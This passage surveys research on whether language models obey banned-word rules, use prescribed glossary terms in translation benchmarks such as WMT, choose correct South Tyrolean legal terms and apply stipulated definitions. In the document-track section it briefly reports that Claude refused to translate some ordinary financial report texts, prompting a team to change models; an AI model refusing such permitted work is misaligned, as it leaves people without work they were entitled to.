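A reward can also favour a phrase for an unrelated reason, such as its length. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) found that four reward models scored sentences higher with a "rather than" clause than without it. Most of the gain came from the extra length, since a clause of the same length with no contrast raised scores nearly as much.

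Overuse isn't limited to English. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) cites earlier work by Juzek in which GPT-4.1 overused a verb meaning "emphasize" in 24 of 34 languages. None of these studies examined technical terms. Raters have little reason to care which name a manual uses for a valve, so a model's preference for one name over another probably comes mostly from the raw text it was trained on.

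### Measuring the pull of a word

Wherever a habit comes from, its strength can be measured. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, calls this strength semantic pressure: the probability that a model would produce a word if nothing forbade it. The formula is

P0 = Σ_s Π_i P(s_i | question, s_1, …, s_(i−1))

Here s is one spelling of the word, such as "Paris", "paris" or "PARIS", and s_i is the i-th token of that spelling. The product gives the probability of one spelling, and the sum adds the probabilities of all the spellings. Rana also multiplies each spelling's probability by the chance that the word ends there, so that "Parisian" doesn't count as "Paris". If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 80% and "PARIS" 2%, and the word ends after either spelling 99% of the time, P0 is 0.82 × 0.99, or about 0.81.

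The study tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model that Alibaba released in 2024, on 2,500 questions that each had one obvious single-word answer. The questions included proverbs ("Don't count your chickens before they ___"), facts ("The chemical symbol for gold is ___") and everyday knowledge ("You use scissors to ___ paper"). Rana measured P0 for the obvious answer, then banned that word by name and had the model answer each question 16 times, for a total of 40,000 answers.

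The more likely a word was without the ban, the more often the model used it despite the ban. Rana summarised the relationship with a logistic curve:

probability of violation = σ(−2.95 + 2.76 × P0), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

At P0 = 0.1, the sum in brackets is −2.67, which gives a violation probability of about 6%. At P0 = 0.9, it is −0.47, which gives about 39%. The table compares the curve with the measured rates.

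| P0 | Questions | Measured violation rate | Curve at the middle of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5% | 6% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14% | 11% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21% | 17% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22% | 27% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 44% | 39% |

The curve fits the averages fairly well. In the top range, its value at the midpoint is five points too low, perhaps because many of those questions have a P0 close to 1, where the curve gives 45%. Individual questions vary widely around the curve, so semantic pressure is better for ranking words by risk than for predicting whether a model will use a particular word.

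The ban reduced this model's use of words it was very likely to choose, but did not reliably prevent it. Words that the model would have used more than 80% of the time without a ban still appeared in 44% of answers with one.

### What happens inside the model

Rana next looked for what distinguishes bans that work from bans that fail. In this part of the study, a question counts as a failure if the model's most likely answer under the ban is the banned word. There were 624 failures and 1,876 successes.

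If P1 is the word's probability with the ban in the prompt, then P0 − P1 is how far the ban lowered it. Even among words with similar P0, the ban lowered the probability far less in failures than in successes. For the 1,071 questions whose answer is normally a single token, the gap between failures and successes was 67 percentage points. Rana acknowledges that part of this gap follows from the definition of a failure, because a banned word can only be the most likely answer if its probability is still high. The gap shows that bans vary greatly in strength, but not why they do.

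#### Feed-forward and attention parts

To look for an explanation, Rana split the banned word's logit into contributions from different parts of the model. This is possible because each attention and feed-forward part adds its output to a running total, called the residual stream, and the model computes its logits from the final total. The next table gives the last layer's contributions (layer 27, counting from 0) when the prompt included the ban and P0 was at least 0.8.

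| Outcome | Feed-forward part | Attention part | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban kept | +9.66 | −1.18 | +8.48 |
| Ban broken | +12.43 | −0.78 | +11.65 |

Whether the ban worked or failed, the feed-forward part raised the banned word's logit and the attention part lowered it. When the ban failed, the feed-forward part raised it more and the attention part lowered it less than when the ban worked. Their combined contribution was 3.17 higher, which would multiply the word's odds by about 24 if all other logits stayed the same. The feed-forward part accounted for 2.77 of that difference.

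Without the ban, the contributions were nearly identical for the two groups of questions, so the words in the failures didn't start with a stronger contribution from this layer. Bans that worked reduced the feed-forward part's contribution, while bans that failed mostly did not.

#### Swapping one layer at a time

These contributions are correlations. To find out which layers carry the ban's effect, Rana used activation patching, which replaces part of a model's internal state and measures how the output changes. The procedure has four steps:

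1. Run a question with and without the ban. At the position where the answer is about to begin, record the residual stream after every layer.
2. Run the question with the ban again, but after one chosen layer, replace the residual stream at that position with the recording from the run without the ban.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and note how much the banned word's probability changed.
4. Repeat for each layer.

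If a layer's state suppresses the banned word, replacing that state should make the word more likely. Rana tested this on 250 questions, half of which the model had failed. Changes in the word's probability are given in percentage points.

| Layer replaced | Ban kept | Ban broken |
|---|---|---|
| 0–17 | less than 1 either way | less than 1 either way |
| 18–19 | +1 to +3 | −1 to 0 |
| 20–23 | +1 to +6 | −5 to −14 |
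| 24–25 | +2 to +7 | −14 to −15 |
| 26–27 | +24 to +38 | −11 to −14 |

Replacing an early layer's state had no effect, because information about the ban could still reach later layers from its place in the prompt. The result for layer 27 isn't independent evidence, because only the conversion to probabilities follows that layer, so replacing its state restores the answer the model would have given without the ban. The results for layers 24 and 25 are more informative. When the model obeyed the ban, replacing their state restored little of the word's probability, so most of the suppression must happen in the last two layers.

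In the failures, removing the ban's influence made the banned word less likely, by up to 15 points, which means that on average the ban had made it more likely. Bans raised the word's probability mainly in failures with low P0, and the average gives these too much weight. Rana drew equal numbers of questions from each range of P0, whereas 70% of all failures had a P0 of 0.8 or more.

### Does naming a word prime it?

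A popular explanation for why models use banned words is priming. An instruction not to say "Paris" contains the word "Paris", which makes the model more likely to produce it. Much of the apparent support for this explanation came from the first version of Rana's paper, which attributed 87.5% of violations to priming. Rana has since corrected that claim, but people still repeat it.

In most failures, the model gave more attention to the banned word in the instruction than to the words "do not", and the first version of Rana's paper took this as a sign of priming. That version did not report how often the same pattern occurred when the model obeyed. The corrected version reports this and also checks more directly for priming by testing whether the ban raised the word's probability (P1 > P0). The last two columns of the table are derived from Rana's counts.

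| Possible sign of priming | Share of failures | Share of successes | Failure rate when present | Failure rate when absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ban raised the word's probability | 27.2% | 12.8% | 41% | 22% |
| More attention to the banned word than to "do not" | 89.6% | 92.6% | 24% | 32% |

The attention pattern appeared in nine out of ten failures but was slightly more common in successes, so it can't explain why bans fail. A feature's frequency among failures means little without its base rate, which is how often it occurs overall. When a manual contains an error, people usually read only the outputs that went wrong, so they can mistake a common feature for a cause.

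Models failed about twice as often when banning a word raised its probability as when it didn't. But this kind of priming can account for at most 27% of failures. Most failed bans were too weak. In 40% of failures, the ban lowered the word's probability by more than 10 percentage points but the model still used the word, and in the other 33% the ban made little difference.

Even the 27% may overstate the effect of naming the word. The comparison is between a prompt with a ban and one without, so any part of the added sentence could have raised the probability. A better test would compare a ban that names the word with one that only describes it. Rana recommends trying wording such as "Do not mention any cities" but did not test it.

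Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, come closer to such a test. They asked Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model, for short descriptions, such as one of an arctic environment. Some prompts banned a concept by name ("white bear"), some banned a description of it ("a large white mammal living in arctic regions"), and others had no ban. The analysis excluded outputs that named the concept, so the paper's report that the model never named it under either kind of ban is true by construction. Of 408 outputs per condition, 375 remained for the ban that named the concept and 380 for the ban that described it, which suggests that the model broke the ban 33 and 28 times, respectively.

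If every missing output was a violation, the violation rates were about 8% and 7%, compared with 10% without a ban. On these figures, naming the concept did little harm, but the ban also achieved little, perhaps because most descriptions would not have mentioned the concept anyway.

The paper's internal measurements do not support a strong version of priming either. Ramnauth and Scassellati trained simple classifiers to detect a concept from the model's internal state. The classifiers detected banned concepts far more readily than concepts the prompt never raised, which is unsurprising because the model has to represent a word to avoid it. But on the whole they detected banned concepts less readily than concepts the prompt asked for.

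The paper also reports that texts written under a ban were slightly closer in meaning to the banned concept than texts written without one (a similarity of 0.284 against 0.275). But texts written under a ban on something unrelated, such as flowers, were closer still, at 0.299. The shift may therefore be unrelated to naming the concept.

Priming probably matters most for words that the model was unlikely to use. In Rana's data, bans on such words seldom failed, but when they did, the ban had typically raised the word's probability. A company that pastes its whole list of banned words into every prompt includes many that are irrelevant to the page being written. Leaving those out seems sensible, although nobody has tested this on real manuals.

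### White bears and forbidden facts

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, reached a conclusion that sounds quite different. The title refers to a psychology experiment in which people told not to think of a white bear found it hard to stop. The team built ReboundBench, a set of 5,000 prompts that give a topic, ban a word and then add up to 1,024 tokens of other text. One asks for a text about farm animals, bans "sheep" and continues with a sentence about cows and pigs. The team then measured the probability that each of nine models would produce the banned word next. They report that bans make the word more likely, and they attribute this to a small number of attention heads in the middle layers. (Each attention part consists of many heads, which work in parallel.)

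The claim depends on what "more likely" is compared with. The paper's main measure is

rebound = log2 p(word after this much other text) − average of log2 p(word after the longest texts)

A positive value means that the banned word was more likely soon after the ban than hundreds of tokens later. This could happen even if bans have no special effect, because models tend to repeat recent words. An instruction to mention sheep might produce the same pattern. Showing that a ban backfires requires a comparison with the same prompt without the ban. The paper defines a measure that makes this comparison, but its main results do not use it.

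The choice of models also makes the result hard to apply to instructions. Five of the nine, including GPT-2 Small from 2019, had no instruction tuning, so for them a ban is little more than text that contains the word. GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's instruction-tuned model from 2025, showed little or no rebound. According to the abstract, rebound grows with longer intervening text, but in the other eight models it fell to half its peak within the shortest quarter of the texts.

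Mann and colleagues switched off each of the roughly 1,000 attention heads in Llama 3 8B Instruct, one at a time, and measured the change in the banned word's probability. Between 15 and 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound. The heads that raised the probability most were in layers 12 to 17 of 32, and those that lowered it most were in layers 8 to 13.

This is compatible with Rana's finding about late feed-forward parts. Switching off a head changes everything that later layers compute from its output, whereas Rana's split of the logit counts only what each part adds directly. A head in layer 14 could therefore matter because of what it causes a feed-forward part in layer 30 to add. The two studies also used different models and tasks. Nobody seems to have applied both methods to one model, so it is still unclear how much the middle and late layers each contribute.

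#### An earlier study of successful bans

Attention heads can also suppress banned words. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, gave Llama 2 7B Chat incomplete statements such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" and banned either the right answer or a wrong one. Because every prompt contained a ban, the comparison is better controlled than one between prompts with and without a ban. Banning the right answer instead of a wrong one cut the right answer's odds more than a thousandfold.

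A reduction that large can still leave many violations. If a model would give an answer 99.9% of the time without the ban, the odds are 999 to 1. Dividing them by 1,000 leaves odds of about 1 to 1, so the banned answer still appears about half the time. This is one reason a ban can have a powerful effect and still fail often, as it did for the most natural words in Rana's study.

Wang and colleagues then divided the model into 1,057 components and ranked them by their contribution to the suppression. The top 35, including 28 attention heads, reproduced the full effect. The ten most important heads gave the banned word about 20% of their attention on average, compared with under 1% for the other heads. The model therefore avoided the banned word partly by attending to it, which fits Rana's finding that such attention was at least as common in successes as in failures.

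The heads also suppressed a permitted word. With the irrelevant word "floor" banned, the model correctly answered "California" 96.3% of the time. When the team described the assistant as being "from California" elsewhere in the prompt, that figure fell to 17.7%, and "San Francisco" became the most likely answer. Llama 2 is an old model and the team designed the prompt to make it fail, but the result shows that a ban can affect words it does not mention. In a manual, this could make a permitted term disappear.

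### From one-word answers to documents

Banned words are unusually hard to avoid when a question calls for a one-word answer, because the obvious answer is banned and a single word leaves no room to rephrase. When writing a manual, the model can restructure the sentence or write less, and it usually has an approved term to use instead. Failure rates as high as 44% are therefore unlikely in ordinary prose, even from the model that Rana tested.

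Vasileva found 98% compliance with single bans. This is consistent with Rana's curve, where even a small 2024 model violates a ban about 5% of the time when there is little reason to use the word. No comparable curve exists for GPT-5.5 or its successors, so it is unclear how they handle a ban on the word they would most naturally use.

Bans are also harder to keep because a manual repeats its terms many times, and the likelihood of a banned term changes from sentence to sentence. "Shut-off valve" may be unlikely after "Inspect the" and very likely after "To stop the flow, close the". In the invented pump example, the token "shut" had a 67% probability at one point before the rules were added. If Rana's curve applied there, the ban would fail about 25% of the time at that point alone.

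When a banned name spans several tokens, most of the risk lies in the first one. Once a model has written "Close the shut", the tokens "-off" and "valve" are almost certain to follow, and the model can no longer avoid the name without leaving a broken sentence. ReboundBench used only single-token words, and Rana's internal measurements covered only the first token of longer ones, so neither study shows how models handle a name like "shut-off valve".

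A company can avoid some of this uncertainty by measuring semantic pressure on its own documents. It gives the model typical tasks from its manuals without the terminology rules and counts how often each banned term appears. This requires no access to the model's internals, so it also works for commercial models. Terms that rarely appear are a minor risk. For terms that appear often, Rana recommends checking the finished text with software. Developers can also block those terms' tokens during generation if the model supports it.

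## Do models use a prescribed term instead of their own choice?

The best measurements of whether models use prescribed terms come from translation with a glossary, which lists the translation that a client or authority requires for each term. The required translation often differs from the one the model would choose by default, and software can count how often each appears. The source text also shows where each term should appear, which a checker would have to guess in a manual written from scratch.

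*SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (Liao and Melero, 2026) gives the example of "pull request", a software developer's proposal to merge changes into a shared project. A translation system may translate this as "solicitud de extracción", which Spanish-speaking developers would understand, but they use the English term. If a glossary requires "pull request", the model has to use that term instead of its own choice, just as it would if a style guide required "isolation valve" where it would normally write "shut-off valve".

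### Sentences with one or two terms

The main public test is the terminology task at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. *Findings of the WMT25 Terminology Translation Task* (Semenov, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 edition, which had a sentence track and a document track. The sentences came from the software company SAP's online help pages, with 500 each for translation into German, Spanish and Russian. Each sentence had its own glossary, usually of one or two terms. The organisers kept only sentences where SAP's editors had corrected the terminology in a machine translation, so the test concentrates on terms that systems tend to get wrong by default.

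Each team translated the sentences without a glossary, with the proper glossary and with a random one. For one sentence, the proper glossary required "Verbrauchsmodell" for "consumption model", while the random glossary gave the German for "include" and "want". The random glossary is a control, because any glossary drawn from the human translation reveals part of the answer and could raise a system's score even if the terms had no special importance.

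Term success is the share of glossary terms whose required translation appears in the output, counting inflected forms. The organisers measured general quality with chrF++, which is based on how much a translation overlaps with a human one in short sequences of letters and words. A score of 100 means the two are identical. The table gives averages over the three languages for six of the systems. The first system probably used OpenAI's o3 model.

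| System | Term success, random glossary | Term success, proper glossary | chrF++, no glossary | chrF++, random glossary | chrF++, proper glossary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-term-guide | 49.2% | 99.1% | 63.6 | 68.1 | 71.0 |
| DuTerm | 46.6% | 98.2% | 61.6 | 66.4 | 70.1 |
| Erlendur | 44.4% | 92.9% | 62.6 | 66.4 | 69.3 |
| CommandA-WMT | 45.8% | 79.9% | 60.7 | 63.7 | 65.9 |
| Laniqo | 42.7% | 99.3% | 55.0 | 60.2 | 61.7 |
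| LC-primary | 38.6% | 70.2% | 57.5 | 61.0 | 61.4 |

With an irrelevant glossary, these systems produced the required term less than half the time, which is a fair estimate of how often their own choice happened to be the right one. This makes it possible to estimate how often the glossary changed a choice that would otherwise have been wrong:

share of the gap closed = (success with proper glossary − success with random glossary) / (100% − success with random glossary)

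When the model's own choice differed from the required term, o3-term-guide used the required term 98% of the time (49.9 / 50.8). LC-primary, which used a model of about 4 billion parameters, did so only 51% of the time, so its headline score of 70% hides how often it ignored the glossary.

Quality scores should also be compared with those from a control glossary of random words. The proper glossary raised o3-term-guide's chrF++ by 7.4 points, but random words raised it by 4.5. Semenov and colleagues found that proper terms helped the best systems more than random words did, with no clear difference for the weaker ones.

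They also found little conflict between term success and general quality. Laniqo had the highest term success and a chrF++ more than nine points below o3-term-guide's, but it was already almost nine points behind without any glossary, so its low score is weak evidence that using the right terms reduces quality. The system generated a hundred candidates for each sentence and chose among them partly by term success, which could have reduced quality somewhat.

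### Whole documents

The document track is closer to how companies work. Systems translated chapters from the Hong Kong Monetary Authority's annual reports, each up to 2,000 English words long, between English and Traditional Chinese. One glossary of up to 1,000 entries covered a whole report, so systems had to identify which entries applied to each chapter.

Because a term can occur many times in a chapter, the organisers changed the scoring. For each term they computed

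min(uses of a required translation in the output / uses of the term in the source, 1)

and then averaged over all terms. If the source names a valve ten times and the translation uses the required name eight times, the term scores 80%. This is a count, and it doesn't match individual mentions. A translation that reasonably replaces one mention with "it" loses marks, while a surplus use in one paragraph can hide a wrong name in another.

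| System | Term success, random glossary | Term success, proper glossary | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommandA-WMT | 58.8% | 83.6% | 60% |
| MeGuMa | 47.7% | 79.5% | 61% |
| Erlendur | 64.9% | 78.7% | 39% |
| STITCH | 46.9% | 72.8% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1-nano (the organisers' baseline) | 43.8% | 54.7% | 19% |

Erlendur closed 87% of the gap in single sentences and 39% in documents. Length may explain the difference, but the languages, subject and scoring also differed, and the team had replaced Claude 3.5 with GPT-4.1 after Claude refused to translate some of the texts. CommandA-WMT did about equally well in both tracks (63% and 60%). Results also varied with the direction of translation, as MeGuMa reached 96.6% into Chinese but only 62.4% into English.

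WMT also measures consistency, which is how often a system uses its own most frequent translation of a term. A system that always uses the same wrong translation gets a perfect consistency score. In the sentence track, a small system called CurTermNLLB scored 88.0 for consistency with term success of only 63.4%, while o3-term-guide scored 87.7 with term success of 99.1%. Term success therefore matters more to a company that wants its own terms in the text.

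### Systems and human translators

In 2026 the organisers dropped single sentences, and WMT (2026) describes two document tracks. The first again supplied a glossary. It covered engineering and technology texts translated from English into Polish and from Spanish into Basque, as well as medical texts for Polish. Polish and Basque words take many different endings, so one term can appear in many forms. The second track replaced the glossary with sample translations, from which systems had to learn the terms.

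Liao and Melero reproduce scores for the first track from the organisers' findings paper, by Charkiewicz and colleagues. The table shows the human reference translation and the eight systems, out of 22 submissions, with the highest average term success.

| Translation | Term success, average | English–Polish | Spanish–Basque | chrF++, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 96.4% | 93.6% | 99.1% | 100 |
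| Agentic-OPUS | 95.7% | 95.4% | 96.0% | 75.3 |
| Cozy-flash | 95.4% | 94.4% | 96.3% | 74.4 |
| HW-TSC | 95.3% | 95.8% | 94.8% | 73.8 |
| Cozy | 95.0% | 93.6% | 96.4% | 75.6 |
| Agentic-Sonnet | 94.7% | 95.2% | 94.3% | 73.1 |
| TaT | 94.5% | 97.2% | 91.7% | 73.7 |
| SalamandraTA v3.0 | 94.2% | 93.2% | 95.2% | 74.6 |
| CUNI-UFAL | 93.4% | 91.6% | 95.2% | 74.4 |

The human reference has the best average only because of Basque. In Polish, five of the eight systems used the required terms more often than the reference did. This doesn't make them better translators, because a person may depart from a glossary on purpose, for instance to avoid an absurd repetition, and the software may have failed to recognise some correct forms in the reference.

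The 2026 scores, in the mid-90s, are well above the 70–84% of the 2025 document systems, but the two years are not directly comparable because the languages and subjects are new and the organisers were revising the measure of term success. The 2026 scores also leave room for many errors in a long text, where even a small failure rate per mention adds up.

### Training on the terms a model gets wrong

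Liao and Melero chose the training data for SalamandraTA, a translation model with 7 billion parameters from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. It reached 94.2% term success, 2.2 points below the human reference, and only two other systems beat it on both term success and chrF++.

Developers commonly teach a model to follow glossaries by fine-tuning it on translations that come with a glossary. In many of these examples, the glossary requires terms the model would have used anyway, so the model doesn't learn from them to consult the glossary. Liao and Melero therefore had an earlier SalamandraTA model translate each candidate example without a glossary. They discarded nearly half of the candidates as easy because the translation already contained every required term, and kept the rest as hard.

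To test the idea, they trained the same base model six times, each time on 76,000 terminology examples, and varied only the proportion of hard ones. They then measured term success on the WMT25 sentences.

| Terminology examples | Term success |
|---|---|
| All easy | 78.7% |
| Half easy, half hard | 86.4% |
| Random sample | 88.6% |
| All hard | 89.9% |

The gain from all easy to all hard examples was 11.2 points (95% confidence interval 9.5 to 12.8), and chrF, a simpler version of chrF++, did not fall. Russian improved most, by 15.7 points, although the terminology examples contained no Russian, so the model had apparently learned to use glossaries in general rather than only memorising particular terms. The practical benefit over ordinary data is smaller, because a random sample from this source already contained many hard examples and came within 1.3 points of the best mixture.

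The same reasoning applies to testing, since a model's use of terms it would have chosen anyway is little evidence that it follows the glossary. Liao and Melero suspect that their selection rule would also help with style guides and lists of words that must stay untranslated, but they did not test this.

For the WMT26 documents, the released model worked inside a larger process:

1. Software split each document into chunks of about 500 words.
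2. For each chunk, it passed on only the glossary entries whose source terms occurred there.
3. The model translated the chunk.
4. A quality-estimation model, CometKiwi, scored each segment, and SalamandraTA revised the segments with low scores.

The second step can fail if the software doesn't recognise an inflected form of a term, because the model then never receives the entry and has to produce a term without it. Some errors in the final text therefore come from failed lookups, and making the model follow prescribed terms more reliably would not fix them.

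### When a better quality score means a wrong term

The fourth step exposed a conflict between terminology and quality scores. CometKiwi estimates translation quality from the source and the translation, without a human reference. It learned what good translations look like, and good translators avoid clumsy repetition.

The Polish glossary prescribed one translation, "klapa bagażnika", for both "boot lid" (British) and "trunk lid" (American). One source text mentions "both the boot lid and the trunk lid", so a translation that follows the glossary has to read "zarówno klapa bagażnika, jak i klapa bagażnika", or "both the boot lid and the boot lid". The revision changed the second mention to "pokrywa bagażnika", a different name for the part. This improved the style but violated the glossary, and CometKiwi's score rose by 0.13.

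Across the revisions, CometKiwi consistently gave higher scores to the edits that lowered term success. Liao and Melero therefore added a second condition, so that the process accepts a revision only if it raises CometKiwi's score and does not lower term success over the document. They expect the same conflict in any system that uses a quality score to improve its translations. They leave open what the ideal Polish sentence would be.

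The source text uses two names for one part, from two English dialects. A human editor would probably name the part only once in the translation, since the Polish reader gains nothing from the second name, but a count of terms would penalise that too. A manual written in Simplified Technical English shouldn't contain such a sentence, so a controlled source text should make this kind of conflict rarer.

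Quality scores from general-purpose models can be just as unreliable here. Semenov and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the glossary and had them look for errors in the translated financial reports. Each error added to a penalty score according to its severity. For the system STITCH, the glossary raised the penalty from 105 to 174 according to GPT-4o, but lowered it from 90 to 57 according to GPT-5. The team found that GPT-4o sometimes marked a term as wrong when it matched the glossary exactly, so they gave more weight to GPT-5. A company that uses a model to rate its manuals could be penalising terms it requires.

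### How strict should a glossary be?

Some researchers think systems should treat a glossary as advice. Jaswal (2025), in *It Takes Two*, describes DuTerm, in which a dedicated translation model produces a first version with the required terms and GPT-4o then edits it. DuTerm came second to o3-term-guide on chrF++ in the WMT25 sentence track. The paper concludes that letting GPT-4o handle terms flexibly gives better translations than strictly enforcing them.

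Its results don't support this. Jaswal compares the same three conditions as WMT, none of which lets GPT-4o depart from a proper glossary when the context calls for it. In the glossary condition, the editing prompt includes an instruction to make sure all required terms are used correctly. With that instruction, DuTerm used at least 98% of the required terms in each language, compared with 39–47% without a glossary. Its quality scores were also the highest of the three conditions, eight to nine points above those without a glossary.

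Those scores cannot prove the opposite either. SAP's editors produced the reference translations and made sure the translations used SAP's terms. chrF++ rewards overlap with the reference, so a translation that uses the prescribed terms would score higher than an equally clear one that uses other terms. Researchers would have to ask readers whether strict use of a glossary makes a text better or worse to read, and neither study did.

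*Improving Term Evaluation in Machine Translation* (Dahan, Peng and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence for flexibility, though in a different kind of document. It studies scientific texts translated from English into French by people and by four systems. Scientific authors vary their terms freely, so "machine translation" may become "MT" or "automatic translation". The team measured whether translations preserved this variation, with abbreviations translated as abbreviations and shortened forms as shortened forms. The systems varied their terms less than the human translators did. Giving the systems a glossary made their terms more accurate and consistent, but also suppressed variation that the authors had intended.

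Term success measures whether the required word is there, while Dahan and colleagues measure whether the translation reflects the author's choice of words. They accept that any departure is an error where a glossary prescribes a single form for reasons such as safety or trademark, so the stricter measure is mostly the right one for a maintenance manual.

A glossary that lists only the full name of a part doesn't settle whether the name can be shortened. For example, a pump procedure might say "Close the isolation valve" and then "Make sure that the valve is fully closed." Under a strict count, the second sentence is missing the required term. If the pump has only one valve, the short form is harmless and easier to read, but if it has two, the mechanic may check the wrong one. The company has to decide whether its rule allows short forms, because a model or a checker cannot work that out from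 the glossary.

Measures of terminology now range from very lenient to very discerning. *North Small Translate* (2026), a paper on a translation model from the company Cohere, uses one of the simplest. It counts a glossary entry as a success if the required form occurs anywhere in the translation, so a text that uses the correct name once and a wrong one later would still pass. *TermJudge* (2026) judges how a document handles its terms instead of counting matches, which suits scientific prose. But a regulated document needs a check of every mention, and a departure that a judge finds reasonable may still breach the standard.

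### One Italian term, two German ones

In the WMT tests, the glossary usually specifies which word to use. Legal translation is harder, because one term can have several prescribed translations and the right one depends on the meaning. South Tyrol, a province of Italy with about 300,000 German speakers, has its own legal German. A commission standardises the terms, and public authorities must follow its decisions. Germany, Austria and Switzerland often use other words. A collective bargaining agreement is a "Tarifvertrag" in Germany and a "Gesamtarbeitsvertrag" in Switzerland, but a "Kollektivvertrag" in Austria and South Tyrol. A text that uses the wrong country's term may mislead readers or be legally invalid.

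In *Let's Tackle This Translation Task* (2026), Di Natale, Chiocchetti and Alber tested models on 250 Italian sentences that each contained an ambiguous legal term. For example, "procedura concorsuale" translates as "Insolvenzverfahren" in insolvency law but as "Wettbewerbsverfahren" when it means a competitive examination for a public post. The prompt supplied the right and wrong German terms, and the model had to use the context to choose the right one. They counted how often the correct term appeared in the translation. Some models could write out their reasoning before answering, and the table gives the average length of that reasoning in tokens.

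| Model | Reasoning | Correct term |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | none | 64.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 80 tokens | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 313 tokens | 86.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | none | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94 tokens | 78.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 869 tokens | 87.2% |
| Qwen3 Plus | none | 73.6% |
| Qwen3 Plus | 93 tokens | 61.2% |
| Qwen3 Plus | 1,547 tokens | 82.8% |

Each Italian term had only two or three candidates, so a model choosing at random would be right a third to a half of the time. A score of 65% is poor against that baseline. Longer reasoning helped all three models that allow a comparison, but Qwen3 Plus did worse with brief reasoning than with none. Even in the best result, about one term in eight was wrong, although the prompt contained the right answer. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

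The written reasoning of Qwen and DeepSeek models suggests why errors persist. The models tended to translate as if there were only one variety of legal German, and sometimes chose a term because it seemed more frequent or more formal, which is a doubtful reason in law. They also didn't always adapt the rest of the sentence to the term they chose.

*Beyond Simple Term Injection* (Di Natale, Chiocchetti and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of the same kind of translation, found that reasoning gave little benefit when the model only had to insert a supplied term, but clearly helped when it had to choose between meanings. Without a glossary, even leading reasoning models had trouble finding the South Tyrolean terms, and small translation models trained on local legal texts remained competitive. High scores for inserting terms are therefore poor evidence that a model can tell which term applies.

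### Rewriting within one language

Most manuals in controlled English start as ordinary English, which a writer or a model rewrites with the approved terms. Few tests cover this rewriting. The translation studies do not include it, and tests of required words check only whether each word appears somewhere in the text. Eurac Research, the South Tyrolean institute behind the legal test, plans a benchmark that would include drafting legal texts in South Tyrolean German as well as translating into it.

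Results from translation may not apply to rewriting or drafting in the same language. When a model translates "shut-off valve" into German, it has to replace the English words anyway, and the glossary supplies the replacement. When it rewrites an English manual, it could copy "shut-off valve" from the old text and still produce a good English sentence. If it drafts from scratch, the prompt doesn't contain the old name, but it also has no source term to point the model to the glossary entry.

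A company could build its own test similar to WMT25's. It would collect sentences in which its editors had replaced a wrong name, then have the model rewrite the unedited versions twice, once with the proper glossary and once with an irrelevant one. The difference in the number of approved names between the two sets of rewrites would show how far the model follows the glossary when its own choice would have been wrong.

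## Do models keep to a definition that differs from ordinary usage?

A stipulated definition is harder to follow than a prescribed term, because a model can use the right word and still get the content wrong. In the invented pump procedure, "isolate" means closing the isolation valve and locking it. To write or read that procedure correctly, a model must apply the definition when the prompt contains it, and keep applying it when other text in the prompt, such as an older manual, uses words in their everyday senses. If the model sees only page 40 of a manual that defines "isolate" on page 2, it must notice that a definition is missing.

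### Applying a definition

The best-known test of whether models keep to an unusual definition is Redefine, one of 11 winners of a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023, *Inverse Scaling*). Each of its 1,244 items gives a familiar symbol or word a new meaning, followed by a simple question about it. One item redefines π as 462, and the model must choose whether its first digit is 4, which follows the redefinition, or 3, which follows the usual meaning.

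People find it trivial to apply a new definition such as "Redefine π as 462", and those who checked a sample of the questions agreed with the answer key every time. In every series of models tested, however, the largest model did worse than the smallest, and in over half of the series the largest did no better than guessing. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt. But most of these models had no instruction tuning, so they processed the redefinition as text to continue rather than a request to carry out.

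The strongest models now hardly ever fail this test. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *When Local Definitions Are Missing*, gave the same 1,244 items to three recent models. GPT-6-astra followed the redefinition in 99.8% of them, GPT-5.6-terra in 95.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in only 63.0%. Without the redefinition, both GPT models chose the usual meaning about 98% of the time, so they weren't just picking the odder answer. DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September 2026, so a recent model can still do poorly.

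#### When the definition matters several steps later

Redefine items need only one step of reasoning. *Pitfalls of Scale* (Stringli, Lymperaiou and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models, the newest of which was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on a harder version of the task. It redefined 15 constants and 16 units of measure. Some redefinitions assigned a new value, such as 4.5, 500 or −10 for π, and others replaced one constant with another, such as π with Planck's constant. The questions also had three levels of difficulty. For π, the easiest task was to give its first digit, the next was to multiply it by 3, and the hardest was to calculate the Earth's surface area.

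The team called a response "anchored" if it gave the answer that would have been correct before the redefinition. The table shows results for Meta's Llama 3 models on the hardest questions about constants. The last three columns are for the most extreme redefinitions.

| Model | Correct with no redefinition | Anchored, new value | Anchored, swapped constant | Anchored, swapped constant, multiple choice |
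|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 53% | 13% | 20% | 20% |
| Llama 70B | 80% | 13% | 33% | 73% |
| Llama 405B | 73% | 27% | 53% | 93% |

Larger models anchored more often, and Stringli and colleagues conclude that they reason less flexibly. However, the 405-billion-parameter model never anchored on the two easier levels when the constant was given an extreme new value and the model could answer freely. It had trouble with questions where the constant was only one part of a calculation.

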